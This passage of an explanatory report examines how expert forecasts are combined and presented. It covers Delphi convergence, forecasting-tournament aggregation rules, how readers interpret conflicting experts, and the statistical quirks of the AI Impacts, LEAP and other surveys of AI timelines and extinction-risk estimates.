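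Suppose five people forecast that a technology will arrive in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2060, and it eventually arrives in 2055. Their mean is 2043. If each of them sees that figure and moves halfway towards it, the new forecasts run from mid-2036 to mid-2051. The mean is still 2043, so the panel's central forecast is no better, but the range no longer includes 2055.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use explains why the members can still feel that they have learned something:

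average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + variance of their forecasts

Before the exchange, the figures are 260 = 144 + 116. Afterwards, they are 173 = 144 + 29. The members' average error has fallen only because their forecasts are now closer to one another.

A reader who sees only the final round can't tell whether the forecaster at 2060 heard a convincing argument or simply felt uncomfortable disagreeing with the group. The narrower range reflects real knowledge if an argument convinced her, but if she deferred to the average, it hides a view that the panel still had reason to consider. The organizer can avoid most of this loss by publishing the first answers beside the last ones, with the reasons people gave for changing their answers.

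How much people revise their first answers may indicate how accurate those answers were. On 75% of the Pennsylvania questions, the person with the best first answer in each group changed it less than the others did, and on every question the person with the worst first answer changed it more. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes making use of this pattern by accounting for how strongly people hold to their own estimates. The idea is promising for factual questions, where a stubborn person may know the answer, but much riskier for distant forecasts, where stubbornness could just as easily come from pride or a public commitment to an earlier prediction.

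### Combining forecasts in the intelligence tournaments

The largest tests of combining rules came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups forecast about 500 questions, such as whether a leader would stay in power until a given date, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team, won. Most of the accuracy figures use the Brier score, the squared penalty described earlier.

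In *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls to forecast 261 events over two seasons. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast. In the polls, people stated probabilities, either alone or in teams of up to 15. The market was more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But the team polls were more accurate than the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. Recalibrating usually means pushing a forecast towards 0% or 100%.

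Other researchers found large gains over the simple mean. Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, applied the same correction for over- or underconfidence to everyone's forecasts and then averaged the log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and gave a better forecast on 86% of the problems. Allowing for differences between individuals as well raised the Brier score improvement only slightly, to 28.2%. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used a simpler rule with one adjustable number that controls how far to push the average. It beat several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people.

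In theory, the median falls somewhere between the mean and these adjusted averages. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that random errors distort a mean near the ends of the scale. Suppose five people should all say 95%, but carelessness makes them say 60%, 90%, 95%, 97% and 99%. Nobody can err upwards by more than five points, so the one large error lowers the mean to 88%, while the median stays at 95%. But the median does not correct the underconfidence described earlier, which arises when each member has only part of the panel's evidence.

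A plain median can still be very accurate if the panel is good. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes Good Judgment's claim that the median of its superforecasters was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team's forecasts. The company was describing its own success, and the margin came more from selecting and training the forecasters than from using the median. The same paper argues that one tournament scoring rule rewarded people for stating more extreme probabilities than they believed. It estimates that exploiting this could have given an advantage of 10% to 20%, too little to change the winner.

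A follow-up study, *Crowd Prediction Systems*, found that small groups of elite forecasters beat larger, less select ones, while markets and polls were about equally accurate. The study covered 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions over four years, according to *Elite-Only Financial Markets* by Robin Hanson, an economist who worked on a rival team.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that extremizing average forecasts (pushing them towards 0% or 100%) generally helped in the tournament, but that the average of a superforecaster team often needed little or no extremizing, probably because the team had already shared its evidence. Discussion and extremizing are partly substitutes, so an organizer who extremizes the result of a long Delphi risks counting the same evidence twice.

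### Why the winning rules may not work for distant dates

The adjusted averages performed better because the researchers used hundreds of resolved questions to learn who forecast well and how far to adjust the average. A panel forecasting a single distant technology has no such record, so its organizer would mostly be guessing, and a bad adjustment can make the forecast less accurate than leaving the average alone.

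The published gains are also averages over all the questions, so they do not show how each rule performed when the forecasters were split. If half a panel says 5% and half says 95%, the mean is 50%, and the usual adjustments do not change it. A tournament organizer can accept that result because scores are averaged over hundreds of questions, but a planner facing one such split has to find out what the two camps disagree about.

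Some evidence on longer horizons is encouraging. Atanasov and colleagues found that polls had their biggest advantage over markets at the start of long-running questions, when the outcome was furthest away. But the long questions in that tournament lasted only months, and the forecasters received regular scores that helped them correct their habits. People forecasting 20 years ahead don't get that feedback.

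A panel asked for a date also gives a quantity, which may have no upper limit, while a probability can't go above 100%. The first answers in the Zurich experiment show how much this matters:

| Question | True value | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometer in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 130 | 132 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border, km | 734 | 1,959 | 300 | 338 |
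| Zurich's population gain in 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 10,000 | 8,178 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 170 | 174 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 250 | 285 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 4,000 | 6,039 |

The median was closer to the truth than the mean on five of the six questions, often by a huge margin. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, did slightly better than the median. Forecasts of how many years remain until some technology arrives can be distributed the same way, with most answers fairly low and a few enormous, so the case for the median is stronger for dates than the tournaments suggest. But the median was also too low on all six questions, and less than half the true value on three of them. Using the median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it doesn't correct an error that most of the panel shares.

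### How readers take conflicting experts

In three studies published in 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson compared how people respond to two equally credible sources that contradict each other and to two that agree on something vague. For example, one expert might say 2030 and the other 2050, or both might say "2030 or 2050". The reader has the same two dates to consider in each case. People generally preferred the vague agreement. The preference was strong when the outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when it was bad. Whether the outcome was good or bad, they found the conflicting sources less credible.

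Daniel Benjamin and David Budescu found much the same in a 2018 study of sea-level projections. The forecasts were precise but conflicting, imprecise but in agreement, or both conflicting and imprecise. People rated the conflicting precise forecasts least favorably. Their own estimates stayed closer to the experts' forecasts when those forecasts agreed on a range. People gave ranges that were too narrow when the experts' ranges differed.

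In their follow-up experiment, the overlap between the ranges had the most effect on how people rated the forecasts. People treated overlapping ranges, or one range inside another, much like agreement, and ranges that only touched or didn't meet as conflict. When the set was lopsided, people gave narrower ranges and placed their best guess further below the average of the forecasts. This is worrying for anyone reporting a small group of experts with unusually high estimates, because readers seem to discount the part of the range that comes from that group.

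These results give organizers an incentive to hide disagreement. A panel split between 2030 and 2050 would look more credible if it announced that "experts agree on 2030 to 2050", but its readers would no longer know that there were two camps. Publishing the conflict is still better for anyone who can investigate it. The organizer should explain why the experts disagree, since readers may otherwise take the conflict as a sign of incompetence.

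### What readers imagine inside a range

Readers given a range have to decide which values inside it are most likely. In three studies published in 2015, Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory found that people varied widely in how they did this. Some pictured something like a bell curve, with the middle values most likely, while others did not. People were more likely to picture a bell curve if they were better with numbers or if they saw a best estimate along with the range. Simple graphs reduced the differences between readers.

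Adding a best estimate therefore helps readers when a forecast has one central cluster, but it can worsen their understanding when the panel is split. After one defection, the earlier ten-member panel has five people centered on 2032 and five on 2060. If the organizer publishes "2032 to 2060, median 2046", many readers will picture a peak around 2046, where almost nobody on the panel puts much probability. Numerically skilled readers may be the most likely to make this mistake.

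In eight studies with 7,334 participants, published in 2022, Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig found that people combine verbal forecasts differently from numerical ones. When two advisers each gave a 60% chance, people tended to average the forecasts and stay near 60%. When both said "likely", people more often concluded that the event was "very likely". The pattern also held for unlikely events and for choices about what to buy.

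Either response can be right, depending on whether the advisers have separate evidence, as in the earlier coin example. But these readers responded differently depending on whether the forecast came in words or numbers. A government that reads "likely" in two assessments based on the same research could easily become too sure. The publisher can reduce that risk by giving a number and saying how much the assessments' sources overlap.

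None of these reading experiments compared the decisions of people shown a panel's median with those of people shown all of its individual answers. In the closest study, Lace Padilla and colleagues in 2017 compared hurricane maps that summarized a storm's possible paths with maps that drew many individual paths. People often misread the summary as showing the storm's size. With the individual paths, they had a better sense of the probabilities but worried too much about places directly under a line. Readers of a chart of expert forecasts might likewise give too much weight to a single dot, especially one close to a date they already had in mind.

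In the Zurich experiment, some students saw only the mean of the group's guesses and others saw every guess. After revision, the guesses had shifted so that the truth lay further towards the edge of the group, and this shift was larger when students saw only the mean. But these students were panel members revising their own guesses, and the mean they saw was badly wrong on most questions, so the result is weak evidence of how outsiders read a median.

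The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could take forecasts from united and split panels on questions that have already resolved, and show each reader the median, the median with a range, or every answer. Readers would then decide how much to spend on protection against an event, or whether to pay for more information first, and the researchers could compare their losses across the three formats.

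## Surveys of AI researchers: how wording and averaging move the date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. Four times since 2016, it has surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Each time, it has worded some questions differently for randomly chosen parts of its sample, and the forecast dates have differed by decades.

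The most quoted date comes from the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. They define HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to consider when this would be feasible, regardless of adoption, and ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

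### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, not a full curve. Half the sample received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. The other half received three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and filled in the probability of HLMI within each.

The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a lopsided bell curve that starts at zero, so it can't put any probability in the past, and has a long tail to the right. With t as the number of years from the survey, its height is

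f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / [Γ(k) × θ^k]

Here k sets the shape, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The fitting program searches for the k and θ that minimize the squared differences between the person's stated probabilities and the curve's.

For someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years, for example, a curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years fits well. It gives 10% by year 5, 50% by year 20 and 88% by year 50, where the person said 90%. Some fits are much worse, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't match every set of three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, shows a respondent who gave 90% within 150 years but whose fitted curve gives 99.98%. But replacing the gamma distributions with curves that pass through all three points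 barely changed the combined forecast.

The last step is to average the individual curves at each year, a method called a linear pool. For HLMI, the average curve from 1,714 answers reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

### Why 2047 is not the median researcher's date

An average curve can reach 50% at an earlier date than most of the individual forecasts it combines. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 40%, 45% and 95%. The average is 60%, so the average curve has already passed 50% by 2045. Two of the three researchers still put the chance below 50%, so the median of their individual 50% dates is later than 2045.

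The year 2047 is the median of the pooled distribution, but many readers mistake it for the median researcher's answer. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field from April 2026, describes the survey as having found "a median estimate of a 50 percent probability of HLMI by 2047". The mistake is easy to make, since both figures are medians and Grace and colleagues themselves call 2047 the "median year" when they compare it with other forecasts.

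In the raw answers, the median researcher's date for a 50% chance of HLMI depends on the question's wording, and neither wording gives 2047. Among those who filled in years, the median answer was 20 years, or 2043. Among those who filled in probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, which puts the date at about 2063.

Mistaking 2047 for a median makes little difference to the date itself, because Adamczewski found that taking the median of the curves instead of their mean gives very similar 50% years. But it misleads readers about what the number represents. They will assume that half the researchers expect HLMI earlier and half later, and that a few extreme answers can't have moved the date, though neither has to be true of an average.

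In the published chart, the narrow band around the average curve shows how precisely the sample estimates the average, not how much respondents agree. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, and Grace and colleagues warn in the caption that this does not mean opinions converged. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

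### Asking for a year or for a probability

Because respondents were assigned a wording at random, any large difference between the two halves must come from the wording. The average curve reached 50% in 17 years for those who filled in years and in 34 years for those who filled in probabilities.

The medians of the raw answers show the same gap at every horizon. The table's middle column comes from the gamma curve above. The curve's three inputs (5, 20 and 50 years) are the median answers from the half of the sample that filled in years.

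| HLMI within | Chance implied by the median answers in years | Median answer when asked for the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 81% | 50% |

The effect also appears with less abstract questions than HLMI. AI Impacts asked when machines could do the work of a retail salesperson. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance of this by 2043 was 50%. Among people who gave years, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% by 2043. A reader who saw only one of these results would get a badly distorted idea of how much the experts know about when this job could be automated.

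It is unclear why the wording matters so much. One plausible reason, which has little to do with AI itself, is that people take a hint from the numbers in the question. Someone asked for the chances of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that the interesting part of the forecast lies in that range and spread her answers accordingly. Someone asked to name a year for 10% has to pick a date when HLMI is barely possible, which for most people is soon, and may then choose the other two dates by stepping forward from it.

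Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the same study, that they don't know which wording is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. This is reasonable, but it makes the 2047 date partly a product of the survey's design. If AI Impacts had used only the first wording since 2016, the 2023 headline date would have been about 2040, or about 2057 with only the second.

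The 17-year gap is also larger than the change that made news, a 13-year fall in the 50% year for HLMI between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. Researchers' answers did move, though. AI Impacts used the same mixture of wordings both times, and even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the 37 years from the combined 2022 survey. Wording makes the level of the forecast unreliable, but it affects comparisons between surveys that ask the same questions much less.

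### Every task or every occupation

Another 774 answers were about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents again had to consider feasibility, not adoption. The average curve for FAOL reaches 50% in 2116, which is 69 years later than for HLMI.

This order is inconsistent. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. A consistent forecaster should therefore expect FAOL no later than HLMI. The reversal appears in the medians of the raw answers whether respondents gave years or probabilities, so neither a few odd replies nor the question format explains it. Respondents asked for years gave a median of 20 years to a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years to a 50% chance of FAOL. Those asked for probabilities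 gave medians of 30% for HLMI within 20 years and 2% for FAOL.

If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, by far the largest in the survey. But the questions differ in more than their definitions, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may have put FAOL later because they allowed for wars or other disasters, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. Among people who filled in probabilities, the average chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. Even if a disruption would rule out full automation entirely, respondents would need to put the chance of one within 20 years at about 65% to account for the difference.

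The order of the questions is a better candidate. Before the FAOL question, people had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go and forecast that too. Someone who has just spent a minute on the hardest job she can think of will probably give a later date for all jobs. The HLMI question covers the hardest tasks as well, since it refers to every task, but it doesn't make anyone think of one. (The most common category for the last occupation was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, so many of these computer scientists expected their own kind of work to hold out longest.)

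If question order explains the difference, the FAOL answers may be more careful. Their dates could also be too late, because a single vivid example can lead respondents to overlook everything else.

Some respondents may have answered a different question from the one asked. Grace and colleagues suggest in their preprint that, in testing, people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or taken full automation to mean that employers had replaced everyone. The blogger thezvi similarly guesses in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents expect people to keep AI out of at least one job somewhere. The instructions ruled out that reading, but survey respondents don't always follow instructions.

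AI Impacts estimated the date a third way, by asking researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then projecting that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This only mildly supports the earlier date, because each answer covers one area of AI, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the typical one.

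Most of the gap probably comes from how people read and approached the two questions, because the definitions differ so little. AI Impacts could test this by putting the sequence of occupations before the HLMI question for a random half of respondents, and adding the assumption about disruption to the FAOL question for another random half. Repeating the two blocks unchanged shows that the gap persists but can't show which difference causes it.

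For now, a pension planner who asks when AI researchers expect machines to be able to do all human work should hear both the HLMI and FAOL dates, but she usually won't. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### "Never" and very distant dates

Some respondents think the event will never happen, and a survey has to decide how to count them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom faced this problem in 2012 and 2013, when they asked four groups of researchers about machine intelligence and received 170 responses. Their definition was easier to meet than AI Impacts' definition, because the machine only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

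The median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people gave very distant dates. For a 90% chance, the median was 2075 and the mean 2183. Respondents could also tick "never", and 28 of the 170 did so for the 90% question. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of both the median and the mean. Counting them as later than any date would have moved even the median past 2075, because the middle of all 170 answers falls about 60% of the way through the dated ones instead of halfway.

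AI Impacts kept "never" answers in its surveys by converting them to numbers. In 2022 it used the latest year that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 it used 100 million years. A value that large makes a plain average of the dates useless. In Adamczewski's table of the raw answers, the mean time to a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) is 784,000 years, while the median is 70. About three "never" answers among the roughly 390 people who filled in years would produce that mean.

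Averaging probabilities avoids the problem. A person who says "never" or "10,000 years" contributes close to 0% at every date and can't lower the average by more than one person's share, so it hardly matters whether "never" is coded as a thousand years or 100 million.

Skeptics still strongly affect the upper end of the curve. When Adamczewski reran the published method on the FAOL answers, the average reached 50% in 2110 (the paper has 2116) but did not reach 80% until 2843. The average stays below 80% as long as the doubts of people who expect FAOL very late or never account for more than a fifth of the panel's total probability. The 2843 date poorly describes what anyone in the survey believes. It mostly reflects a sizable minority's doubt that FAOL will happen within any period worth planning for, which a direct count of those people would show more clearly.

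### A different way to combine the same answers

Adamczewski made four changes to the 2023 analysis. He used the more flexible curves, showed the middle half of the individual forecasts, merged the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, and took the median of the curves for each year instead of the mean. The results differ considerably at the two ends.

| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
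| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The merged forecast puts 60% of its probability into the 55 years between 2048 and 2103. The published HLMI curve spreads the same 60% over 79 years, and the FAOL curve over almost 800. Much of this extra confidence comes from using the median. On every question Adamczewski tried, the median curve started below the mean, because a minority with early dates pulls the mean up, and finished above it, because a minority with late dates holds the mean down. The median leaves out both minorities, so it understates the panel's uncertainty.

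He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or dates, and he calls the plain mean a reasonable option. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, but so many curves sit at 0% or 100% in a given year that the result jumps to one or the other. The method worked only if he capped the extreme probabilities, and the result then depended on the cap. It roughly matched the plain mean when he treated every forecast below 10% as 10% and every forecast above 90% as 90%. He thinks this discards a lot of information, since the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

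He is much more confident that showing the spread is an improvement, and rates his confidence "very high". The merged median for full automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of the experts put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 60% or more. For 2103, the middle half of the estimates runs from 25% to 100%.

These ranges make one of his suggested summaries look unwise. For readers who want a single sentence, he proposes saying that AI experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That is better than giving only a median year, but a quarter of the experts gave full automation more than a 60% chance of becoming feasible before 2048.

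The FAOL answers are the most divided. For 2040 and 2060, most respondents give very low probabilities and a few give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, with far fewer answers in between. For 2500, most respondents are almost certain, but a minority still give much lower probabilities. The HLMI answers are also spread widely but never split so clearly into two clusters.

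The median for 2100 is nearly meaningless on a panel like that, because it depends on which cluster is slightly larger, as it did with the two camps in the ten-member panel. So the case against median pooling for FAOL is stronger than Adamczewski's "very low" confidence suggests, and it would be most honest to publish the histogram.

Some of the distance between the clusters may reflect which question wording each person got. Half of the sample gave probabilities for FAOL at 10, 20 and 50 years. The last of those is 2073, so their positions in 2080 and 2100 come from extending a fitted curve beyond their answers. The other half chose their own dates and tended to choose earlier ones.

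The same goes for the range of 1% to 60%. Two researchers with identical beliefs could give answers at opposite ends of it because one was asked about tasks and filled in years, while the other was asked about occupations and filled in probabilities. Adamczewski accepts this, and notes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. Interviewing researchers from both ends is worthwhile if they hold different views about AI, but it will reveal no disagreement if they only answered different questions.

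### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the forecast is now a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098.

| Survey | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
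| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row may not be fully comparable with the others. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in October 2025 by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes all four surveys as very similar, with almost identical questions from year to year. Portfolio gives separate dates for HLMI and FAOL, so the researchers evidently did not adopt Adamczewski's merged headline. But he wrote in 2024 that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future surveys. That code can take either the mean or the median of the curves, and Portfolio does not mention which one produced 2042.

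A switch to the median would probably not explain the five-year fall, since the two methods gave similar 50% years on the 2023 data. But it could easily change the 10% or 80% dates, so comparing those across surveys would be risky without knowing the method. The 2022 date also moved from 2059 to 2060 because the researchers later cleaned the data differently. Portfolio gives the earlier figure, which AI Impacts published first, and the table gives the later one.

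The sample also changed. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, compared with 15% the year before. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analyzed 1,580 responses. The 2042 date reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024, more than 18 months before the results appeared. That is a long delay for a forecast whose date had moved by 18 years over the previous two surveys.

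### Who answered

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. Critics worry that researchers who fear AI were more likely to take part, which would inflate the estimates of risk and perhaps make the forecast dates earlier.

AI Impacts tried to keep people's interest in the topic from affecting who responded. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. In a pilot, people offered $50 responded much more often than people offered nothing, so the researchers offered the payment to everyone. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% both for the whole sample and for people who had hardly thought about the subject.

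The known imbalances among respondents are small or probably made the forecast date later. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a balanced sample would probably have given a date slightly before 2047.

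These checks make it unlikely that a committed group of worried researchers produced the results. They are less informative about the 85% who, for other reasons, did not respond, and they mostly concern extinction risk, not dates. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably underweights staff at the leading AI companies, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey. The heads of those companies expect faster progress than most experts do. If their staff agree with them, the survey includes too few people who expect early dates, though the size of the shortfall is unknown.

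### Counting people instead of averaging them

AI Impacts often reports extinction risk as the share of respondents who gave at least a certain probability. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The headlines mostly used the median instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they all announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

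The three kinds of summary can give different impressions of the same answers. In the table, the first question asks how likely it is that the long-run effect of HLMI will be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The second asks for the chance that AI advances cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 2023 mean comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put a version of that second question to an audience at Harvard.

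| Question | Year | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome from HLMI | 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Extremely bad outcome from HLMI | 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar loss of power | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar loss of power | 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | 51% across three wordings |

On the first question, the median stayed at 5% from 2022 to 2023, while the share giving at least 10% fell by ten percentage points. On the second, the median doubled from 2023 to 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Across the three wordings of the extinction question, the share giving at least 10% rose only slightly, from about 47% in 2023 (weighting each wording by its number of answers) to 51% in 2024.

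The median jumps because people like round numbers. When many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%, the median is 5% if fewer than half the respondents say 10% or more, and 10% if more than half do, so it can double when one respondent in twenty changes their answer. In the 2023 survey, one wording asked about extinction resulting from people's inability to control AI. 51% of respondents to that version answered 10% or more, giving a median of 10%, compared with 47% and a median of 5% for the general wording. Extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, and the four-point gap could be partly chance, but the medians suggest a twofold difference in risk.

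The share of respondents who meet a threshold depends on the threshold chosen and, because so many answers are round numbers, on whether people at exactly 10% are counted. Grace and colleagues write "at least" 10% in some places and "greater than" 10% in another, but only "at least" can be correct for a question wording where 51% of people qualified and the median was 10%. A share also doesn't show how far above the threshold people are. Publishing shares for two or three thresholds largely solves this. In 2024, for example, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

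The share of researchers who see a risk of catastrophe also doesn't measure how much they worry about it. Portfolio mentions another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about fake videos.

AI Impacts has not made shares of researchers its headline result for dates, where they would be just as useful, although the raw answers from 2023 contain them. Of the researchers who filled in years, about 15% gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines able to do every task, at least an even chance by 2030, and about 15% did not expect an even chance until 2073 or later. Of those who filled in probabilities, about 15% gave HLMI at least an even chance by 2033. Under either wording, at least one researcher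 in seven thought HLMI had at least an even chance of arriving within ten years, which a government could not have learned from the headline year of 2047.

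## How current AI forecasts report disagreement: LEAP, AI Futures and Metaculus

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey and averages the answers into one curve. Three other widely quoted sources of AI forecasts treat disagreement differently. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveys the same experts every month and measures how much their forecasts differ. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes its members' forecasts under their own names. Metaculus, the public forecasting website, combines everyone's forecasts into one curve that changes whenever someone updates their forecast.

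### How LEAP works

LEAP began in June 2025. According to Murphy and colleagues, 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys: 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions, and panelists explain their answers in writing. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

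The organizers wanted people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and they compared the respondents with everyone they had invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of invitees. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, and the main results barely changed. But reweighting can't correct for differences within a group between people who responded and people who declined. If the company staff who find time for a monthly survey expect slower progress than their colleagues who declined, counting each of them twice will still understate how fast the group expects progress to be.

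For most quantities, each expert gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts, so LEAP can report disagreement among experts separately from each expert's own uncertainty. LEAP asked what share of US working hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The median expert said 18%, and the paper gives three ranges around that figure.

| Range for 2030 | Values | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' central forecasts | 9% to 30% | Disagreement |
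| Median low value to median high value | 9% to 28% | A typical expert's own uncertainty |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | Both together |

The first two ranges are almost identical, so even an employer who picked out the expert with the best arguments would have a broad range.

Overall, disagreement accounts for 51% of the variation in forecasts and uncertainty for 49%, but the split changes with the forecast horizon. For AI-assisted working hours, disagreement makes up 35% of the variation in the 2025 forecasts and 47% in the 2030 forecasts. For the share of drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, it falls from 59% for 2030 to 52% for 2040, so a planner can't assume that experts always agree more about the near future.

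The spread matters most when it includes both growth and decline. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. But a quarter of the experts expected the number to fall by at least 4%. A college deciding how many accountants to train would want to know about that quarter, which the median alone doesn't show.

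LEAP's full reports contain these ranges, but its short posts often don't. One survey asked when AI systems would beat a benchmark score that superforecasters had set on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. The February 2026 post on the results gave median dates of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the full report also described a disagreement about what the milestone would mean. Several superforecasters expected an early date partly because the test has many questions on weather, sports and finance, where AI has an advantage in data, and because researchers test so many systems that one may pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down AI's progress, but the post did leave this disagreement out.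 A range of dates would not have shown it, because people who agreed on the date disagreed about the milestone's importance.

Questioning the same people repeatedly also reveals changes that an average hides. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this could help separate real changes of mind from noise. In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Of the returning panelists, 15% had raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% had lowered it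 by more than a point. Surveying different people each time could have produced the same two averages without showing that anyone had lowered their forecast.

### The 23% chance that nobody had asked about

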